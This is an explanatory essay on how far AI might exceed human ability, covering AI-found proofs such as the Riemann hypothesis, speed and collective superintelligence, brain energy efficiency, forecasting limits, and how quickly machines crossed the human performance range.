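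The proof that Tao had warned about came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that a standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a number x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For the primes below a trillion, the error is at most about a million. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

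The proof has 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs a day later. A person reading eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it at one line a second, or 97 years at one line a minute. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the version in ordinary mathematical writing runs to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

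The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from, so a text that no one understands doesn't qualify. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true and can rely on it in other work, whether or not they call the 17 million lines a proof.

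### Are the ideas in AI proofs foreign to us?

A proof can be unreadable because it is long and badly written, or because it uses concepts that people don't have. Only the second would be evidence for closure. The best evidence comes from results that experts have had time to study closely. In October OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, under which the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x stays below x raised to some fixed power less than 1, such as x<sup>0.99</sup>. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. It relies partly on techniques developed by Alexander Dunn, who called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

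Theoretical computer science has a similar case. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several central problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. One of the two experts who wrote up the proof recognised the approach, having thought of it years earlier. A doctoral student had tried it by 2023 without success. The expert gave the student's unpublished notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, and each disproved the conjecture that the approach was aimed at in less than half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. So a person had already had the decisive idea, and the missing step was to apply it to a mathematical object from a 1982 paper.

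People can also improve on what a machine finds. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), solves a decades-old problem about how to connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm uses no randomness and takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked the algorithm, made it clearer and simplified it, which they could not have done without understanding it.

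The picture is less certain for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new kind of mathematics. He used Claude to map five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three found without it. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12 out of 35, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. Zador notes that he isn't a mathematician and that the map was made automatically, with steps assigned to fields largely by the names of the files and results. But the result fits Tao's remark in March, which Zador recalls, that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before.

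The step that most surprised Alpöge also used familiar material. The proof builds on a method Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler, related problem, and part of it uses a known construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested applying theta lifts one after another in a chain whose length is the square root of the size of the problem. For the primes below a trillion, that would be a million lifts. A person would be less likely to think of chaining so many. The proof is strange in its scale and in how it combines known ideas, as we would expect from a mind that had read every field of mathematics and had far more working memory than we do.

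All this evidence is biased, because experts can describe only the parts of a proof that they have understood. If some of the 17 million lines contain a truly foreign concept, experts will explain those lines last. The evidence is also recent. In September, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that mathematicians found another AI proof, about the flow of fluids, nearly incomprehensible. Only a few months have passed since then, which is not long in mathematics, even for human proofs. The case for closure would become much stronger if specialists worked on one of these proofs for years, with AI systems that were good at teaching, and still could not produce a shorter account that they understood.

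Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that commentators at first took for a mistake. Go professionals learned from moves like that one, but they had years to study a few surprising games. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. If AI systems begin to produce improvements to AI at a similar rate, the people in charge of them could lose track of how the newest systems work, even if they could have learned each improvement individually.

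## How far above human ability could machines go?

Machines could be far more capable than people without having any ideas that we couldn't understand. They might just think faster, or work in much larger numbers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that work together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, much as people do things that other animals can't.

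Machines could far exceed human ability through speed or numbers alone, even if their minds were very similar to ours. Only a higher quality of thinking requires a mind that differs much from a human one.

### Faster minds

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which Bostrom expected digital minds to have ten advantages over biological ones. Several concern speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, so a brain can be only about 60 centimetres across if a signal has to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. A computer with optical links could be roughly 1,000 kilometres across and meet the same time limit.

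These ratios don't show how much faster a machine would think. A brain's synapses all work at once, while a chip has to reuse the same circuits to imitate them. Cannell put human thought at about ten tokens a second, so by that measure a language model that writes 100 tokens a second is ten times as fast as a person, not ten million times. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that one graphics chip from 2021 could do the calculations for a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Engineers would therefore need about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of the network at once. It is easier to run many minds on hardware like this than to run one very fast mind.

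The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that faster thinking would help a machine much. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise his example of a dog that will never beat a decent human player at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. They answer that an AI might think better as well as faster, because it might form more powerful mental representations than people have. They add that engineers might one day copy a human brain into software, and that such a program would start with human abilities rather than a dog's. Another objection is that intelligence may have an upper limit. In reply, they cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. Walsh is right that speed can't supply a missing ability, but people can already do mathematics, engineering and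 AI research, and someone who did a thousand years of any of these in a day would get far more done than anyone else.

### More minds

Adding workers helps less than adding speed when some steps of a job have to wait for others. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that applies equally well to teams. If workers can share out a fraction *f* of a job, then *n* workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

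1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If workers can share 95% of a job but one of them must do the rest alone, a thousand workers finish about 19.6 times as fast as one, and a million still don't quite reach 20 times. A single worker who thought a thousand times faster would finish the whole job in a thousandth of the time. In practice, though, large groups often take on larger problems instead of finishing small ones sooner, which makes better use of their numbers.

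The history of science suggests that adding more researchers brings diminishing returns. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that important advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000, judging by several published lists of discoveries. Such lists are a crude measure, because they may have room for only so many famous results per century. The reader blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what others write. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Machines might organise themselves much better than we do, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

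Digital workers have some advantages over human teams. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing skilled work, while a copied program starts with everything the original knew. Copies could also cooperate more easily. As Sotala explains, members of a large human group are tempted to let others do the work when everybody shares the benefit, and groups spend much effort preventing this. Copies with the same goal and no separate interests would not have this problem.

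Copies can also share what they learn. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their memories every hour, so that each one knows whatever any of them has just found out. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that identical networks can share learning more directly. Each copy calculates from its own experience how its weights should change, and all of them then apply the average of these changes. Developers already train large models this way, with many chips working on different examples. But finished models normally keep fixed weights, so a copy that learns something from one customer doesn't pass it on to the other copies.

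Exact copies share the same blind spots, a drawback that Bostrom's list leaves out. A million copies of KataGo would all fall for the encircling trick that an amateur Go player used against it, and asking them to check one another's moves would do little good. Human groups catch some errors because their members had different teachers and made different mistakes. Developers could get this benefit by training a varied population of AI systems, but they would lose some of the easy sharing that identical networks allow.

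### Better minds

Bostrom also thought that digital minds could have better memories and mental machinery. People can keep only about four or five items in mind at a time, and he suggested that a mind with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that we have to work out step by step.

Sotala takes an example of better machinery from Yudkowsky. We see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, even though the light reaching our eyes is quite different, because our visual system picks out what stays the same. Programmers have nothing similar for code, so they have to read two programs carefully to discover that both calculate the same series of numbers by different methods. A mind with a "codic cortex", built for code as our visual cortex is for sight, might see this immediately. That would be a clear case of cognitive distance producing a capability gap. Today's models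 may have acquired something like a codic cortex by training on huge amounts of code, without anyone designing it.

A digital mind is also easier to change than a brain. Sotala describes a program that makes thousands of copies of itself, alters each one slightly, tests them all and keeps the best. How useful this is depends on how well anybody understands the design. Engineers can easily change any weight in a language model, but they rarely know what a given change will do. Sotala notes that if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow even for the mind itself.

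### Sotala on experts

To find out how much difference a machine's advantages would make, Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asked what makes human experts good and how far a machine could take the same abilities. Sotala accepted that prediction has limits but saw no reason to think that people are close to them. This was a reply to some writers who had argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to be much more intelligent than we are in any useful sense.

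Sotala attributes expertise to pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognises the type of fire and usually knows at once what to do. When the case is unfamiliar, he simulates the options in his head, for example by imagining how much strain each attachment point for a rescue harness would put on the victim's body. Sotala expects machine experts to depend on the same two abilities. He also expects them to develop roughly human-like representations, because human experts learn to use the fewest cues that lead to the right decision, and machine learning has much the same aim. He therefore argues for a large capability gap without assuming that machines think very differently from humans.

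Pattern recognition improves only with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become real experts because they soon find out whether they were right, while stockbrokers and parole officers often don't become experts even after years in the job. A machine needs feedback too, but Sotala points out that it can get much of it from records. Chess players improve by studying old games and guessing each move before they look at it, and a machine could do the same with millions of games, conversations or proofs at once.

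Better methods can also reveal patterns where there seemed to be none. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork before modern meteorology. Programs given only someone's Facebook "likes" can describe that person's personality slightly more accurately than the person's friends can. Sotala suggested that a program might acquire superhuman mathematical intuition by learning from enough worked proofs and checking its steps with theorem-proving software. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 fits that suggestion well.

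Machines haven't yet shown the efficiency he hoped for in learning from few examples. Sotala noted that AlphaGo trained for about a year, while its opponent Lee Sedol had been a professional for two decades. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell notes that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. The machines took less time to learn than human experts do, but needed more games. Needing more examples matters less where a machine can generate its own practice than where each example is rare or expensive.

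Sotala's evidence about mental simulation comes mostly from forecasting. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation. Klein describes a professor who used just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. Since his model was explicit, he could see what to add to it. A machine could build explicit models with thousands of causes and correct them in the same way.

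A machine could also follow many lines of inquiry at once. One of the best forecasters in a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals and contamination after death, and looked into each. A team of AI agents can assign each of these questions to a different agent while another keeps track of the whole inquiry.

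Tetlock's best forecasters, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala infers that they can't have considered vastly more factors than the others, and that a machine might therefore gain a lot from modestly larger simulations. That is possible, but the superforecasters may owe their success to careful habits, which a machine could copy without surpassing them. Their results show that most people predict much less accurately than is possible, but not how much a machine could improve on the superforecasters.

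### Is the brain already near the physical limit?

Cannell expects machines to have less room to surpass us because he thinks the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. If the brain wasted nearly all its energy, engineers could build something equally intelligent that used far less power, or something much more intelligent that used the same power. In *Brain Efficiency*, he reasons that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI reached human level, and an intelligence explosion might compress those decades into a short time. If the brain is close to the limit, AI will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time it catches up with us.

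On Cannell's figures, the brain performs about 100 trillion synaptic operations a second on 10 watts:

10 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000 = 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the heat is at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this comes to

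1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit

One synaptic operation uses about as much energy as erasing 33 million bits would at the theoretical minimum. Yudkowsky had estimated a smaller gap between the brain and that limit, a factor of about half a million, but even that suggests enormous waste.

Cannell replied that a synaptic operation does much more than erase one bit, and compared it to multiplying two numbers with up to eight bits of precision. The brain represents such numbers by amounts of electric charge, and because each charged particle is unreliable, it needs about 100,000 of them for that precision. At roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules each, this takes 1.6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per operation, or 0.16 watts for the whole brain. Sending signals along the brain's wiring needs up to another watt or so. The total is a little over one watt,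 and the brain uses ten, so it would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a machine of its kind.

He also thinks the brain is slow for a good reason. If it ran at a billion cycles a second, it would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun. He claims that the brain strikes a good balance between size, speed, heat and energy, and points out that nobody calls a car inefficient for being slower than light.

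DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the extra energy use in Cannell's estimate comes from engineering rather than thermodynamics. Representing a bit reliably may take a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with noisy electric charges. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally requires at most 16 erasures, which at the Landauer limit use tens of thousands of times less energy than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

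In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". Recovering the energy would take a reversible computer, one that can run its steps backwards because it never throws information away. He doubts that such machines will ever be practical, and hardly anyone is working on them. Interviews with physicists by the foundation Open Philanthropy support part of each position. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that physicists in his field mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter. Physics therefore allows millionfold improvements, but no one knows how to achieve most of them.

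The energy a thought takes also depends on how many synaptic operations it uses. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply 36 by 59 uses 10<sup>15</sup> of them, by Cannell's count, while a calculator needs only a few thousand simple steps. Reasoning about people or plans is probably much less wasteful, but we can't infer how much less from the efficiency of the brain's hardware.

The most damaging objection to Cannell leaves his physics alone. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* said that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". A bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries hundreds of people. With the usual figure of 20 watts for a whole brain, instead of Cannell's 10, a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains:

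1,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50,000,000

A large AI system whose hardware was a thousand times less efficient than the brain could still support the equivalent of 50,000 people who never sleep, though that isn't the same as one mind 50,000 times as good. Cannell accepts that energy wouldn't tightly constrain early human-level AI, but he expects it to become a larger share of the cost. His argument bears more on how fast AI could improve with a fixed supply of chips, and it sets no useful limit on how capable a large system could become.

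### Limits outside the mind

Some problems would be too hard for any mind, however large. Suppose a planner can find the best set of projects to fund only by checking every combination. Each additional project doubles the number of combinations, so a planner with a million times as much computing power could handle only 20 more projects, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Such limits usually apply to the hardest cases and to exact answers. Delivery companies, for example, find very good routes without checking every possible one. Some of the supposed limits are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logical puzzles are.

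Chaotic systems are harder to get around, because small errors keep growing until they swamp the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Extra thinking can't replace the missing measurements. Human history may be similar. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have predicted how.

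But a machine can sometimes deal with something without predicting it. A thermostat keeps a house warm without forecasting the weather. Sotala similarly points out that strong game players can't plan every move from the start, but win by responding better than their opponents as the position changes.

Experiments also take time. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. If a project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting for results, infinitely fast thought makes it only five times as fast. Better thinkers can shorten the waiting by running trials at the same time, replacing some of them with simulations and avoiding the pointless ones. Mathematics needs almost no waiting, programming needs little, and medicine needs a great deal. Genewein and colleagues concede that we can't tell from general limits like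 these whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing.

### The forecasting test

Forecasting lets us check whether such limits already hold people and machines to about the same level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that much of the remaining error is due to chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible.

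The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to the two possible outcomes. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. In Tetlock's tournament, superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything people could find out. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.42 on average, and one who says 65% will score 0.425, so even a perfect reasoner would barely beat a good one. But if a machine noticed evidence that raised the probability to 95%, its average score would be 0.095. Whether error is unavoidable therefore depends on what information a forecaster can find and use.

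So far, the results from 2026 only just fit the prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August, the people led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines that no AI had won before. The team comparison is the better test, because chance plays a larger part in who wins a single contest.

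If both teams are close to the limit, the machines should catch up quickly and then stop improving. Two seasons of near-equality are consistent with that, but equally consistent with machines that are about to pull ahead. The teams may also be level because they read the same news and miss the same things. Averaging their forecasts is one way to test whether they are at the limit, since neither could be if the average clearly beat both. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it looks much less safe than it did when the gap was 20 points.

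### One person, or everyone?

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with trained people who have colleagues and tools. Such people can do much more together than any individual, who could not build an airliner or run a hospital alone. Sotala's 2012 paper discusses James Bach's argument that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any person, so AI would only give us more of the same. Sotala answers that organisations benefit from having many members but not from faster thought. They also can't redesign their members' minds, they become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can use them for their own purposes.

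Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that does so in a tenth of the time or less. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited access to new tools could match any machine by first building a copy of it. This standard is far stricter than outperforming the best individual at every task, because a system might do that and still be less capable than a large company, let alone the rest of the world with its own AI tools.

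For a contest between AI and humanity, the fair comparison is with people who have the best tools they can still control. For AI research, it may be more useful to ask whether people add anything to what the machines can do alone. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs no better with the help of a large group of people than without it. The best chess programs probably already gain almost nothing from human help. People could still contribute to algorithm design in November 2026, when three researchers simplified the spanning-tree algorithm that GPT-6.2 Astra had largely devised.

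## How wide is the range of human ability, and is there one scale of intelligence?

However much room there is above human ability, machines must first cross the human range, which is the span of performance from the least to the most able people at a task. If this takes decades, people can study, employ and regulate AI of middling ability long before they face AI that is better than the best experts, but if it takes days, they will have almost no warning.

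### Two claims in one diagram

Yudkowsky's diagram in *My Childhood Role Model*, which places the "village idiot" right next to Einstein, is the best-known argument that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly. Readers usually take it to mean both that there is far more room above Einstein than between him and the village idiot, and that AI would get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly.

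Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose intelligence runs from 0 to 1,000, people range from 50 to 200, and machines gain 10 points a year. Machines would take 15 years to cross the human range and still have 80 years of progress ahead. Or suppose people range only from 99 to 100, but progress there slows to a twentieth of a point a year. Crossing that range would take 20 years.

The 2008 essay mainly argues that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Yudkowsky wrote that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who deserves more of the meat, so it is remarkable that Einstein could use one for physics at all, and a brain designed for physics should do much better. He also argued from anatomy that the human range is narrow. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, they differ by perhaps a few genetic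 "engine tweaks", and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius.

### Why similar brains perform so differently

People differ a great deal if we measure them by results instead. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study of scientific laboratories in which the top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were above average in their field, so the whole population must vary even more. AI Impacts concedes that much of the difference may come from training or motivation.

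Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, attributes much of the variation in human ability to practice in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). He thinks people differ much less in how well they learn than in what they have learned. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the record chess rating, has played for several hours a day since he was five. He would easily beat someone who has hardly played, even if both learn equally fast. Barnett also quotes the educator Sal Khan, who points out that about 15% of people in Western Europe could read four hundred years ago, whereas nearly everyone can today. A priest of the time might have guessed that only 20 or 30% were capable of it, even with excellent schools.

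But some people try hard for years and never manage calculus. Barnett explains these cases with an argument from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A crawling rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is done. A hobbyist whose home-made car is slower than any of them still has two centuries of engineering to do, and would be wrong to expect it to go as fast as the best rocket cars soon after it can crawl.

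Harmful mutations could be the broken fuel tanks of the human brain. Suppose the average child has one new mutation that makes the brain work slightly worse, and each such mutation a person carries lowers their expected number of children by 1%. Mutations then build up in the population until natural selection removes them as fast as they arrive:

100 mutations × 1% = 1 mutation removed per person per generation

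The average person carries 100 harmful mutations, but by chance some people carry 80 and others 120, so people with the same brain design differ in ability. How much they differ depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

Grace's argument undermines the anatomical case for a fast crossing, but it isn't evidence for a slow one, because we would see wide variation in either case. A reader objected that AI might also improve quickly through better versions of a design it already has. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best design anyone has produced, and that a well-funded field would be unlikely to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That situation is less strange than it sounded in 2015. Around 2024, developers got much better results from the same basic kind of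 network by training it to write out its reasoning at length before answering, which is closer to repairing an existing design than to inventing a new one.

### How long machines took to cross

The time that machines have actually taken is better evidence than anatomy. In 2020 AI Impacts estimated it for five tasks:

| Task | First program to human beginner | Human beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
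| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | no estimate | over 30 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years (1998–2018) |
| Recognising images | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program already played about as well as a human beginner, though the early ratings are rough. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall, and no program had a higher rating than every human until 2006. So computer chess spent nearly all of its first half-century inside the human range, much longer than the diagram would lead us to expect. For draughts, AI Impacts (2020) reports that crossing the human range took over 30 years.

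The other dates are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments. For StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, Korzekwa (2020) could show only that DeepMind's program had reached a high professional level by 2018. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human physically can.

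Image recognition is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner's level at 81% correct, the median score of five people who tried to label photographs with five guesses per picture. The network AlexNet passed that level in 2012 with 84.7%, and by 2015 another network had reached 95.5%, slightly better than a person who had practised on hundreds of pictures. But hardly anyone practises this task seriously, so the best possible human score may be higher, and AI may have taken longer to cross the human range.

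Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses chess to question the room above us as well. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference *d* between two players. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the weaker player's average score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

A young beginner at chess has a rating of around 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3600. By that estimate, the gap from the beginner to Carlsen is more than three times the gap from Carlsen to perfect play. Even so, Carlsen would score less than two points in a hundred games against a perfect player. Vinding admits that chess is a limited game. Ratings also probably understate differences near the top, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a program can analyze positions far better than its opponent and still only draw.

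Chess might also be a misleading test because human brains didn't evolve for it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Scott Alexander, 2017) compares a person playing chess to a girl whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so when she needs a calculator for her homework, she has to build a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. People who are better at putting their brains to such unnatural uses might then beat others by a wide margin. However, driving uses abilities that our brains did evolve for, such as recognising and avoiding objects, and by 2017 self-driving cars had also been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

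A reader of his essay suggested a simpler reason why machines seem to stay near human level for so long. People arrange contests with machines only when both sides have a chance of winning, so they don't hold them for tasks like spreadsheet arithmetic. AI Impacts notes that its best-documented cases are board games and that it did not look into arithmetic. Its list therefore probably leaves out some of the tasks on which machines passed through the human range fastest.

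A field can also take much longer to reach superhuman ability than a single program does. In 2017 AlphaZero took only hours to go from random moves to playing chess better than any person, but researchers had needed 60 years to find a method that could do this. The 60 years are the better guide to further progress if it depends on people inventing new methods, while the hours are more relevant if someone already has a method that works far beyond human level and only has to run it.

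### Recent crossings, and Yudkowsky's revision

Machines have crossed the human range much faster since 2022. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts people and models on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific tests. It assigns each test a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, choosing the values so that the difference between ability and difficulty best predicts the scores. On this scale, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, educated people from other fields in February 2024, and specialists with doctorates in May 2025. The lab expected them to reach the level of the top human performers around October 2027.

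The last date is uncertain because the level of the top performers is estimated from only two scores, one in a geography game and one by a three-time Olympiad gold medallist on a mathematics test. AI systems have already beaten people in some contests. They first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the best students still beat them. In July 2026 several systems got full marks.

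The change was even more abrupt at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo. In 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended problems, but OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the division for exact solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that a year later OpenAI's system beat every finalist in both divisions. It solved all five exact problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

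The top of the human range also depends on how many people count as one competitor. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of strong mathematicians had four and a half hours to work on 23 very hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined.

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that the time between the two levels was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won a related bet against his peers, apparently about how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical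 Olympiad. When readers asked what he was taking back, he replied that he had been wrong about the time between the two levels, but he did not withdraw his claim about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's.

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's dates imply a similar period of four years and ten months, from December 2022 to October 2027. That is a tenth of the time chess took, but far longer than the days or weeks that many of Yudkowsky's readers had expected. It is long enough for governments to pass laws and for companies to sell several generations of products.

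A share of calendar time is also an odd way to measure the distance, because AI had few researchers and little computing power in its early decades. Suppose the computing power behind the best systems used to double every two years and now quadruples every year. The last five years would then contain ten doublings, which would have taken twenty years at the earlier rate. Measured in doublings, the human range takes up a good deal more than 7% of the distance.

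Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended the diagram by arguing that today's AI lingers in the human range because it learned from human writing, and that an AI that learned in some other way might not. They reasoned that pretraining takes a network from random weights to something like an ordinary person within months because ordinary writing is plentiful, but that progress then slows because text that shows how to think like Einstein is scarce. Another reader answered that progress on measured tasks has been fairly smooth, with no visible slowdown after pretraining stopped growing so quickly. The argument also fits mathematics and programming less well, because training by reward has made models better in those fields than the people they first imitated.

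### What separates people from chimpanzees

The difference between humans and chimpanzees is the main example of a small change in the brain with enormous consequences. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a modest change made that difference, a similar change in a machine might put it as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

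Brain size alone can't explain the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees. In one sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' range from 275 to 500. The largest brain in the sample was therefore 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was 550 bigger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Yet the two men would not differ in ability nearly as much as a human and a chimpanzee do.

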